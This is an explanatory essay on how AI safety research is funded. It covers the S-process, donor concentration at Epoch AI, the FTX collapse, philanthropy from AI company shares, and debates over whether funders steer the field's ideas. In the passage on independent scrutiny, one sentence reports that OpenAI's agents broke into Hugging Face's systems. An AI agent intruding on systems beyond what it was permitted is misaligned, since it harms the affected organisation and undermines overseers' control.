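The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes Tallinn's money, tries to make more use of disagreement among recommenders. Its procedure, the S-process, uses a panel of them instead of a permanent programme officer. The fund's *SFF-2021-H2-process recommendations announcement* describes a round with six recommenders and three funders.

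The recommenders read the applications and declare their conflicts of interest. A recommender who has a conflict with an applicant stays out of the discussion of that applicant and cannot direct money to it. Each recommender then gives a marginal utility function for each applicant, which states how much another dollar would be worth given what the applicant has already received. This value normally falls as the grant grows, because a group's first $50,000 may pay for its only researcher, while later money may go to less important things, such as a nicer office.

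To see how such numbers become grants, suppose a recommender has $150,000 to divide between two groups, X and Y. She values the first dollar to X at 10 points, and the value of each further dollar falls steadily, reaching zero at $200,000. For Y, the value starts at 6 points and reaches zero at $300,000. The first $80,000 goes to X, because each of those dollars is worth more than 6 points there. After that, she splits the money so that the next dollar is worth the same at either group. Her budget runs out when X has $100,000 and Y has $50,000, at which point another dollar would be worth 5 points at either.

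The other recommenders produce their own allocations. The funders discuss them, simulate what would happen if they entrusted more money to one recommender and less to another, and then settle the final amounts. There is no majority vote, so group Y can still get its $50,000 even if another recommender thinks it is worthless, as long as the funders entrust enough money to the recommender who likes it. The fund says that the method favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everybody finds acceptable.

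The calculation can look more objective than it is, because it turns recommenders' opinions into dollar amounts without making those opinions better informed. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, the blogger thezvi (2025) recalls that as a recommender he spent well over the required hours and still could not seriously investigate all the promising applications, so he relied heavily on rules of thumb. The process is also slow. In 2026, applications closed between April and July, and announcements were due between September and November. Lightcone Commons, a new fund that uses the same method, aimed to take two months and to run four rounds a year.

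Smaller funders fill some of the gaps. Manifund gives individual "regrantors" their own budgets, and projects can receive money within days. The Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in 2026, made more than 820 grants from 2017 onwards, worth just under $35 million in total, or about $43,000 each on average. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, plans to make grants typically below $150,000 and to publish quarterly reports on what it funds and why, according to EA Funds, which runs it.

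### The argument over scoring

Critics within the field complain that its big funders have no written scoring system. In other areas of philanthropy, applicants can often read in advance what earns points. For instance, an American programme that houses homeless people might get up to eight points for providing as many flats as it promised, with independent judges scoring whatever could not be counted. The critics argue that without a scoring system, grantmakers come to favour people and projects they happen to like, and rejected applicants never learn what they should have done differently. They add that most AI safety grantmakers learned the job inside effective altruism and have not seen how other foundations do it.

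Funders reply that scoring would screen out the grants that matter most. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a centre that studies philanthropy, that her approach was to hire grantmakers with deep expertise and trust their judgement, knowing that many grants would fail. Berger's best example is MATS. Coefficient gave it $250,000 in 2019, when it was some students' side project and would have scored close to zero on a rubric that rewarded a track record. The first cohort had five fellows, and the programme had no permanent full-time staff. It now trains several cohorts a year of around 100 people, and it reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

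That is a fair point, but MATS was chosen as an example after it had succeeded, and successes alone cannot show how often the same kind of judgement went wrong. The lack of feedback weakens both sides' case. A malaria funder can check whether infections fell and learn which of its officers choose well. An AI safety funder mostly sees papers, citations and careers, which are poor evidence that a catastrophe has become less likely. Grantmakers therefore rarely find out that they were wrong, which is a reason to distrust their intuition, but there is reason to distrust rubrics too, because they would award points for the same papers and citations.

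But a rubric need not be binding. Grantmakers could write down their criteria, score the application, and still overrule the score if they explained why in writing. This would take some time, which matters when they are trying to double their spending, but it would let applicants and other donors see the reasoning. The S-process doesn't provide that reasoning either, because its numbers show only how much a recommender wants to fund a group.

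### Epoch AI's donors

Funder concentration is the degree to which an organisation or field depends on a few sources of money. It is usually hard to calculate, because charities rarely have to name their donors. The forecasting group Epoch AI publishes every gift of $70,000 or more, so its case can be worked through in full. Epoch AI's *Funders* covers June 2022 to October 2026:

| Donor | Disclosed gifts | Share |
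|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $47,845,707 | 95.6% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $646,000 | 1.3% |
| Jaan Tallinn | $600,000 | 1.2% |
| Likith Govindaiah | $400,000 | 0.8% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | $200,000 | 0.4% |
| Sentinel Bio | $165,000 | 0.3% |
| Girish Sastry | $100,000 | 0.2% |
| Carl Shulman | $100,000 | 0.2% |
| Total | $50,056,707 | 100% |

The largest donor's share is easy to understand but ignores how the rest is divided. Economists therefore also square each share and add up the results. The sum is 1 if there is a single donor and 0.1 if there are ten equal ones. For Epoch AI it is

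0.956² + 0.013² + 0.012² + 0.008² + … ≈ 0.914.

Dividing 1 by this number gives about 1.1, so Epoch AI's donations are about as concentrated as if they came from 1.1 equal donors. Counting Tallinn and the fund he mainly pays for as one donor leaves the number at 0.914. Coefficient's share would still be 92% without its latest grant, $22.7 million in October 2026.

Epoch AI's donor list leaves out smaller gifts, the amount of a grant from Schmidt Sciences, and earnings from contracts. Epoch AI has worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Anthropic, the hedge fund Bridgewater, the British government and the European Union's AI Office, and for simplicity it may not list engagements under $30,000. It also invests part of its funds, including in AI and semiconductor stocks. The missing income would have to total about $46 million, nearly as much as all the disclosed gifts, to bring Coefficient's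 share down to half. That seems unlikely, but contract income could well make Epoch AI noticeably less dependent on Coefficient than it appears from the list. It would also create some dependence on the companies Epoch AI studies. Epoch AI considers whether it will have full editorial independence before it takes on a partner, and it says that it discloses industry sponsorship.

By the same calculation, using Manifund's figures, Coefficient provided 72% of the whole field's funding in 2025 and is expected to provide 54% in 2026. The sum of squared shares falls from 0.54 to 0.33. The field's funding is therefore less concentrated than Epoch AI's, and is becoming more spread out if the forecasts are roughly right. But some of the funders in Manifund's table are not independent of one another. Tallinn and Moskovitz both gave some of the first money to Lightcone Commons, and Tallinn is also behind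 the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Other donors contributed more than $200 million through Coefficient in 2025, but its big multi-donor funds have been for economic growth and reducing lead poisoning.

An organisation whose funding is highly concentrated might not survive a main funder's departure, whatever the reason for it. Such concentration does not prove that the funder interferes. Its effects on which ideas get studied are harder to measure.

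### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

AI safety research lost a major funder in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. FTX was run by Sam Bankman-Fried, one of effective altruism's most prominent backers, and its foundation gave grants through the Future Fund, whose priorities included AI. The fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. Bankman-Fried later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud.

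According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, some grantees had hired people or made plans because of promised grants that never arrived. Others received their grants but then faced demands to return the money. After a bankruptcy, administrators can try to recover what the company gave away before it failed, to repay more of what it owes its creditors. A charity could therefore owe money it had already spent on salaries, although it had done nothing wrong.

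The shortage spread to groups that had never dealt with FTX, because everyone turned to the remaining funders. In 2023 two small grant programmes, the Nonlinear Network and Lightspeed Grants, drew about 500 and 600 applications. The growth of the field explains part of that demand.

In KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for wild animals, told the Associated Press that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. Epoch AI's donor list suggests that this lesson has been hard to apply in AI safety. An organisation can look for more donors, but it cannot easily turn down $22.7 million just because the money comes from its existing donor. It can also keep a reserve and avoid spending money that has only been promised.

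### Money tied to the value of AI companies

Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, in a round that raised $124 million. In early 2025 he and Tuna moved the shares into a non-profit they have not named, so that any large return would go to philanthropy. Tuna told Forbes India that she also wanted to dispel any perception of a conflict of interest. In mid-November 2025 the stake was worth an estimated $500 million, while Moskovitz had about $11 billion of his own and Good Ventures held about $10 billion more. The stake is probably worth several times as much now, since investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and at about $1.5 trillion when it listed that November. The couple has no stake in OpenAI, though their foundation gave its non-profit $30 million in 2017.

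The transfer prevents the couple from personally profiting from those shares, but a higher Anthropic share price still gives them more to donate. Coefficient went further in October 2026, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). It committed to give future shares from its own investments in AI and biosecurity companies directly to a malaria charity, to keep its work on AI policy credibly independent. By default, neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures will keep a financial interest in the companies. The policy does not appear to cover the couple's older Anthropic stake.

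Much larger sums may come from the AI companies and the people who own them. Press reports often add these sums together, although very little of the money has reached a charity. The figures below are from KSL, the *AI safety funder bulletin* and UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which repeats TechCrunch's estimates.

| Source | Promised or set aside | Progress by late 2026 |
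|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's seven founders | 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price | A pledge |
| Anthropic's employees | About $23 billion (estimate) | Many cannot sell or give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's matching of employees' gifts | About $53 billion (estimate) | The company has reserved more than 550 million shares |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | 5% of the company, about $80 billion | $200 million committed to studying AI's effects on workers |
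| OpenAI Foundation | $1 billion in 2026, across all its causes | $130 million in grants announced by August |

The dollar values change with the share price. Transformer valued the founders' pledge at $37.8 billion in early 2026, and by November it was worth three times as much, although nobody had promised a larger fraction.

Anthropic matches gifts by long-serving employees at three to one and by newer employees at one to one, so a long-serving employee who gives $1 million in shares may direct $4 million to a cause. Some of this will go into donor-advised funds, accounts from which donors recommend grants later. The employee has then legally given the money away, but a working charity may not receive it for years.

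The Public Benefit Fund will be a company wholly owned by Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. Anthropic's board can add a further 2% of the shares each time Anthropic's value rises by half. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations, but as of October had not explained how it would govern the fund. Unless Anthropic creates an independent board, it will decide which research into the risks it creates gets funded.

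None of these promises is solely for AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation also works on disease, economic change and support for communities. Manifund estimates that the foundation's AI safety grants for 2026 may come to $250 million. At least one of Anthropic's founders intends to give to a savings scheme for American children, according to the US Treasury secretary. Still, TechCrunch's interviews suggested that employees' money would go largely to AI safety research and to groups linked to effective altruism.

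Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. Berger's often-quoted figure of roughly $40 billion assumes that donors would give away a tenth of that each year. American law requires private foundations to pay out only about 5% a year, which would halve the figure. Even a twentieth of that lower amount would be about $900 million a year, nearly as much as Coefficient is expected to spend on AI safety in 2026.

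### Does this money compromise the field?

Critics of this funding worry mainly about its effect on independent scrutiny of AI companies. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI asked Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, to help analyse the breach. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that such scrutiny is coming to depend on how highly investors value the companies. As long as the next wave of grants comes from AI shares, a safety group that seriously damaged the industry would also shrink its own future budget.

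Donors' ties to AI companies can affect which groups get funded even if the donors give no orders. Transformer, which is funded mainly by Coefficient, quotes a prediction that donors from the industry will be reluctant to "bite the hand that feeds them" and will favour charities whose aims suit their employers. A group that wants to stop AI development would then get less than one that helps companies make their models safer. Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, says this is already happening, and that Coefficient refuses to fund her group because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. The refusal alone is weak evidence, because a funder with no shares in AI companies might also refuse if it doubted that protests work.

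Holden Karnofsky co-founded Coefficient, works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei. He led the latest revision of Anthropic's safety policy, which requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. He has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the kind of non-profit that might do these reviews. A reviewer can refuse such donations, as METR does, but only if it can find money elsewhere.

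Those who welcome the money point out that the field is hardly independent now. Organisations that get most of their income from Coefficient must stay on good terms with it. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, and if several hundred of them became large donors, a group that one donor had turned down could ask another. Berger said in July that he did not expect Coefficient to play an overwhelmingly dominant role. The money is also more secure than Bankman-Fried's in one respect, because Anthropic sells a real product and so nobody should be able to reclaim donations of its shares as the proceeds of fraud.

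But several hundred donors who all hold the same stock are less of a safeguard than they seem. Adding them would lower the sum of squared funding shares, which treats each donor as separate, even if they would all lose their money on the same day. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (November 2026), Austin Chen of Manifund asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose 80% of their value within two years, and suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are also heavily exposed to AI. One commenter on a draft reported an estimate of 10% from the AI model Claude, but would personally have guessed higher. These are only guesses, but nearly all the field's big donors face this risk.

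The field could be well funded even after a crash of that size. The founders' pledge would still be worth about $22 billion, roughly 12 times what all the funders in Manifund's table expect to give in 2026. Organisations would be at risk if they had grown on the assumption that prices would hold, much as some grantees relied on FTX's promises when they grew.

The field currently has more trouble spending money than getting it. EA Funds argues that too few organisations can hire people and run projects, and too few people are willing to found them. Coefficient planned to hire about 70 people in 2026 across all its causes. In *The Flood*, Leicht writes that the shortage of organisations may do harm in political advocacy. Washington has only a handful of groups working on AI safety, most with similar tactics, and if newly rich AI employees all give to those few, the spending will be conspicuous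 enough to provoke a backlash. Leicht would rather donors first build a wider range of groups, including some that can talk to politicians the existing ones do not reach.

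## Do a few funders and institutes decide which ideas about advanced AI are heard?

Critics of AI safety organisations believe that the field's dependence on a few donors has largely given those donors control over its thinking, though such dependence does not automatically do so. They claim that funders choose what researchers study, that fear of losing grants discourages dissent, that a closed social circle decides which ideas matter, and that the field has far more influence on policy than it should. Each claim needs separate evidence, and cause is hard to establish for all four. Donors look for people who share their beliefs, so a researcher who agrees with a funder may have agreed long before the grant.

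### Cremer and Kemp's objection

The best-known critique from inside the field is *Democratising Risk* (2021), by Carla Zoe Cremer, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Luke Kemp of CSER. They accept that studying human extinction is worthwhile but object to the dominant framework for doing so, which they call the techno-utopian approach. It combines transhumanism, the view that people should explore becoming, or giving rise to, beings with longer and richer lives; total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the total well-being in the universe, whoever has it; and strong longtermism, the view that choices should often be ranked by their effects on the far future. Few people hold all of these beliefs. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which only 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the wider family of theories that includes utilitarianism.

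These beliefs affect the definition of existential risk. Bostrom counts any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest feasible economic productivity and control over nature, as an existential catastrophe. By his definition, a billion years of sustainable and fair living without major new technology would be in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Toby Ord later defined existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, but did not specify what that potential is. He wants humanity to make itself safe first and then reflect at length on the question. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can say which risks threaten humanity's potential without already having some idea of what it is.

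They also distrust the arithmetic. Expected value is the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. One low estimate they cite is that 10¹⁶ people could still live even if humanity never leaves Earth. Reducing the probability of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then save an expected

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives,

or 100 million. By this reasoning, a project with that tiny effect is better than one that will certainly save 50 million people alive today. But nobody can measure such a small change in probability, so the answer depends on a guess that the numbers make look scientific. Cremer and Kemp fear that governments could use reasoning like this to justify emergency powers. Their main example is a paper in which Bostrom discussed worldwide surveillance, with everyone wearing cameras and microphones, as a defence against technologies that could destroy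 civilisation.

They first propose separating the science from the ethics, so that someone estimating how likely a catastrophe is does not have to settle how good the far future could be. They want researchers to adopt methods from climate science, which considers the hazard itself, how exposed and vulnerable people are, and what harm the response might do. They also want the field to recruit people with a wider range of values and to put its policy proposals to assemblies of ordinary citizens. They argue that this would improve accuracy as well as fairness, citing models in which diverse groups solve problems better than groups of individually stronger members. Such models are weak evidence that a citizens' assembly could judge whether an AI system is deceiving its developers. The case for assemblies is much stronger for deciding how much risk to accept, which is not a technical question.

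Some reviewers replied that the techno-utopian approach did not exist, or was not dominant. Cremer and Kemp describe it as an ideal type that no single author has to hold in full, which makes their claim hard to test. They support the claim with the field's most cited works and did not survey researchers' beliefs. Another reply is that people can worry about extinction without accepting longtermism. Cremer and Kemp agree, so their objection is mostly to how the field defines and ranks risks.

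Part of the critique is also out of date. In 2021 Cremer and Kemp complained that leading authors recommended research into safe AI and hardly considered stopping dangerous technologies. Since then the Future of Life Institute has called for a pause and MIRI for a complete halt. Wider participation might well strengthen such demands, since evidence cited by Cremer and Kemp suggests that citizens are often more averse to risk than their governments.

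### Does dependence on donors discourage dissent?

Cremer and Kemp said that they lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper. More than 20 people reviewed it, and the pair had approached about half of them because they expected them to be sceptical. The published version was the 28th. They said that some senior scholars tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared offending funders. These scholars told them privately that they and their institutes could lose grants from donors such as Open Philanthropy if they criticised central figures in effective altruism. Others thanked the pair for saying what they would not dare to write themselves.

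Cremer and Kemp added that they did not know whether the fear was justified, and that many reviewers from the movement had argued with them fairly. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, replied that he was sorry about what had happened and would be excited to fund serious criticism of its ideas. Cremer and Kemp republished the paper in 2024 as a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*.

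This is good evidence that some people were afraid, but it is no evidence that a funder punished anyone. Fear alone can suppress criticism, because a cautious director who gets most of their organisation's money from one donor may discourage a critical paper without being asked. MacAskill's offer was generous, but people close to the movement's donors would still have decided which criticism deserved money. If criticism was successfully suppressed, there would also be no paper to find. A better test would compare how often applicants get grants after criticising a funder with how often similar applicants who haven't criticised it do. Outsiders cannot run this test because the big funders publish the grants they make but not the applications they reject.

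At least one outlet that depends on Coefficient's money, the news site Transformer, has published a long critique of the field's closed culture, *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. In it, a former OpenAI employee describes more direct pressure from an employer. The employee says that policy, communications and legal staff combed through the company's papers for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to pass this review. The account comes from one anonymous person, but an employer can block a paper, which a donor to an independent charity normally cannot do.

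The complaint extends beyond AI safety. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, reports an argument by Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who introduced a special issue of the journal First Monday on AI and power. They argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can say in mainstream publications.

### Do funders set the research agenda?

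If grants determined what researchers study, money for a topic should usually arrive before the papers. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a dataset posted on LessWrong, allows a rough check. It covers 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, including grants and the founding of organisations, and uses preprint counts to measure researchers' attention. Money and attention rarely moved together. Preprints on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a neural network, rose from about 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025, although the compiler found only about $1 million in grants for interpretability. In AI governance, grants rose before publications did, from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. Philanthropy may therefore have created much of the research on AI governance, while interpretability grew mostly without philanthropic grants.

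But the dataset leaves out what companies spend on their own research, and Anthropic does a lot of interpretability work. Transformer reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, publicly called the enthusiasm for interpretability misguided and blamed "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". The small total of grants is evidence against his claim about grantmakers, but not against his claim about Anthropic. Grantmakers may also have had an effect that the dataset misses, because they pay for training programmes whose students then choose interpretability. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, academics who study language models, joked that their colleagues had taken it up because students needed advisers, funders needed recipients and there was free pizza.

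When a topic loses its funding, it can be just as hard to tell whether donors led researchers away from it or followed them. MIRI's early speciality, the mathematics of idealised agents, became less attractive to donors after 2020, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*. By then it was clear that powerful AI would probably come from large neural networks, which the theory did not describe. Donors and researchers could both have lost interest for that reason, without influencing each other.

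In the same dataset, government funding overtakes philanthropy around 2023. That result depends on counting $159 million for Britain's AI Security Institute, much of which pays for the institute's own work, so Coefficient can still dominate the grants open to charities. Even so, a researcher whom Coefficient turns down has more alternatives than in 2019.

Funders can also shape a field through the methods they pay for, even if they favour no particular conclusion. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) notes that a computational paper can cost less than $1,000, while a rigorous study of how people interact with AI can cost hundreds of thousands. A $100,000 grant might pay for a hundred computational papers or part of one such study. Programmes such as Britain's Alignment Project have mostly supported technical work, and the field's fellowships train newcomers in the same methods.

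The political philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson made a similar complaint in a short *Science* editorial, *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023). They wrote that companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from current products. They argued that technical research alone was inadequate and called for a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. For example, a model that obeys its user perfectly can still do harm if the user is a landlord who wants to exclude certain tenants. The editorial is an argument and does not measure where the money went.

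*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares citations to the work of five AI companies and six American universities, using 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, of which it classes 1,178 as safety and reliability research. It divides credit for each paper by its authors' affiliations, so a company with two of the four authors gets half the paper and half its citations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety work than any of the universities. Across all generative AI research, the companies had about 1,500 papers and 120,000 citations, or 78 per paper, compared with 22 per paper for the universities.

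Citations measure attention, and researchers have good reasons to pay attention to whoever builds the best models. Strauss and colleagues also found that only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with serious problems that arise once products are in use, such as misinformation or bad medical advice. They suspect commercial incentives explain the companies' figure. Academics have no such products to protect, so a lack of data may better explain the universities' figure, since companies hold most records of how people use their models.

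*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), a larger study of AI research in general, examined about 49,800 papers and found that work funded by the biggest technology companies was becoming less common at top conferences but more influential in citations. The method for identifying funders can make mistakes, and the result does not explain why other researchers cite this work. The money may pay for better research, or the companies may choose groups that were already strong. Neither citation study covers philanthropic funders, so the two are better evidence for the influence of companies than for the usual claim about effective altruism.

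### How closed is the circle?

Shared beliefs can spread without anyone paying for them. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes how this happens in a field it calls an epistemic community, meaning a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. It analyses four activities that reinforce each other: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. In the paper's opening example, a computer science student reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of advanced AI, then joins one of the forums and decides on a career reducing those dangers. The student then takes a job at an AI company and spends evenings reading safety papers on the same forums.

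Ahmed and colleagues explain how the community recruits and keeps people, and how its ideas reach companies and governments. Their analysis cannot establish that the ideas are wrong. It also cannot establish that AI safety is unusually closed, because they chose not to study neighbouring communities in depth. Medicine also has career advisers, specialist journals and prizes.

The field's history makes it more plausible that a small group decides which ideas are heard. According to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, MIRI and Bostrom's institute produced most of the field's influential early articles. Researchers still use their terms, such as "alignment" and "corrigibility" (the property of accepting correction). Personal connections mattered too, as when Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, then MIRI's lead donor, who became DeepMind's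 first investor. Campos and Schiff also quote Lazar and Nelson's description of AI safety as a "near-monoculture".

Some of these connections persist. Paul Christiano, who founded the charity from which METR grew, is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient, according to Transformer. To join the Alignment Forum, a website for research discussion, people must win the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in ordinary machine learning venues. One answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Working this way is efficient, but some specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability keep rediscovering existing methods.

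Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure the separation between AI safety and AI ethics, which focuses on present harms such as discrimination. They collected 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, used keywords to label each paper and author, and examined who had written papers together. About 83% of collaborations were between authors with the same label. To check whether this could be due to chance, they compared it with the results of randomly shuffling the labels many times. 5% of papers provided more than 85% of the connections between the two groups.

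Ethics researchers, however, were almost as likely as safety researchers to write with people in their own field (68% of the time, compared with 74%). More than half of the authors with at least two papers also had a mixed record, so the division is less sharp than the headline figure suggests. People in any speciality tend to work together, and a comparison with two other neighbouring fields would help show whether 83% is high. The study may also miss the most closed part of the safety community, because it excluded preprints and the forums where many of its members publish.

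AI safety and AI ethics papers overlap more in subject than in authorship. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 1,780 safety papers and 1,770 ethics papers. Safety researchers wrote more about risks from future capabilities, and ethics researchers wrote more about injustice and harms that had already occurred, but both worried about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. The safety papers came partly from a list of 35 well-known laboratories, so the sample may underrepresent people outside them.

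How people define the field also affects how closed it looks. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, start from a simple definition that counts any project aiming to prevent or reduce harm from AI as safety research. That would include work to fix software that unfairly rejects job applicants. They argue that this definition conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their field. Someone could therefore work to make AI safer without being considered part of the field.

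The harshest critique comes from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. They group seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that the ideas behind the pursuit of artificial general intelligence go back to twentieth-century eugenics in Britain and America. They also argue that racism and other discriminatory attitudes remain widespread among the people pursuing it, and that these people use the language of safety to evade accountability.

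The history of an idea can help explain why a group finds it attractive, but it cannot show what most members now believe or whether advanced AI is dangerous. Bostrom's 1996 email supports the accusation in one prominent case, but a claim about a whole movement would need evidence about many more of its members. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that attributing bad motives to the founders of AI safety tends to end useful argument, as does dismissing ethics research as insufficiently technical. The TESCREAL label also groups people who want to build general AI with people who want to prevent it. Gebru and Torres urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols, instead of general ones. MIRI, which comes from the tradition they criticise, also wants companies to stop trying to build superintelligence.

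### Influence on policy

AlgorithmWatch, a European group that campaigns on the effects of automated decisions, thinks the field's ideas suit AI companies too well. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) argues that warnings about superintelligence treat its arrival as inevitable, so governments discuss how to align it when they should be asking whether anyone ought to build it. Such warnings also cost companies little in the short run, because profits are safe if AI stays under control and would no longer matter if it didn't. Rules against discrimination or manipulation, however, would affect products already on sale. This argument about incentives applies poorly to groups that want to halt AI development, since a halt would be very expensive for the companies.

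The paper's main example of direct influence is a fellowship through which Open Philanthropy's technology policy programme placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy was paying, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, for fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. It also reported that RAND, a research organisation with large grants from the same donor, had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI.

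A fellow's presence shows access, but not that the senator acted differently. Heinrich was interested in AI before Katz arrived, having helped found the Senate's AI caucus three years earlier, in 2019. Drafting part of an order is much closer to real influence, though officials may have asked RAND for help because it had expertise they lacked, and they could have rejected its advice. The arrangement is still a legitimate concern, because a donor who pays for much of the available expertise affects which advice officials are likely to hear.

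Criticism from the American right has a different target. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that a company turns regulation to its own advantage, for instance by supporting rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged from long experience of corporate spin that Clark and Dario Amodei were sincere. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, agreed that Anthropic's employees were sincere but thought the company still benefited, because its existence made building dangerous AI seem acceptable.

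People can sincerely support rules that also help their employer, so the rules are better evidence of regulatory capture than anyone's motives. Anthropic supported California's 2025 law on safety frameworks and incident reports, which places its main duties on large developers, including Anthropic. That does not fit the usual pattern of capture, in which the burden falls on small competitors. A large company might still prefer a mild law to a strict one, and other proposals could favour such a company more clearly.

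The accusations from the two political sides are hard to reconcile. Loi and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that longtermist ideas fitted well with the politics of the current American administration. A month later, an adviser to that administration attacked Anthropic for spreading fear. Both could be partly right if they meant different people, but neither account describes the whole field, since the technology industry includes both enthusiasts for rapid development and people who fear it.

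Opponents of regulation also have far more money for politics than one would guess from the fellowships. Leading the Future, a political group that supports candidates friendly to the industry, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. That was over five times the $18.4 million in governance grants that *A genealogy of AI safety* recorded for 2023. Meta alone spent about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, though not only on AI. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

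Spending is an imperfect measure of influence, because one well-placed adviser may achieve more than a large advertising campaign. The outcomes of policy disputes are more informative. In 2024 safety groups backed a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe. The legislature passed it, but OpenAI, Meta and many investors opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. At the federal level, President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. The field has had access to policymakers, but they have not reliably adopted the policies it wanted.

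Governments have very likely heard about concerns other than extinction. Campos and Schiff write that AI ethics has had unusual success for a new policy subject, and that government strategies very commonly include long sections on it. Those sections are not the same as enforceable rules or budgets.

### Shared beliefs and purchased ones

The history of AI safety only partly fits the idea that funders bought people's beliefs about advanced AI. If they had, we would expect people to adopt those beliefs when the money arrived, drop them when it stopped, and agree with whoever was paying. But Yudkowsky and Bostrom were worried about advanced AI in the early 2000s, when the subject had hardly any money, and their later donors mostly came to them because they found the arguments convincing.

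Some prominent supporters also never needed the field's grants. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to make modern AI possible, left Google so that he could speak freely about its dangers. That month he and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Open Philanthropy had given money to the Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, so it helped Hinton's view to be heard, but it had not paid him to hold it. Bengio's independence from the field's usual donors is less clear now, because he has since founded LawZero, a safety organisation with funding from several of them. The two scientists' support shows that someone can reach this view without being paid for it. It does not prove that they are right, and other eminent researchers think the danger is exaggerated.

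People in the field disagree about a great deal. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) draws on interviews with 17 experts, who said the movement had relied too much on theory, done too little independent thinking, been too insular and supported the leading AI companies. Some also thought that campaigning for a pause had been unhelpful. Adam Gleave, who founded the research charity FAR.AI, said that the community had quite possibly been harmful for the world. The interviews were informal and the sample was not representative, but people who were repeating a funder's views would be unlikely to talk like this. This is only limited evidence against the claim that funders decide which ideas are heard, because the experts were arguing about how to make AI safe, and a selection of people who work on AI safety will contain few who think the whole subject is a distraction.

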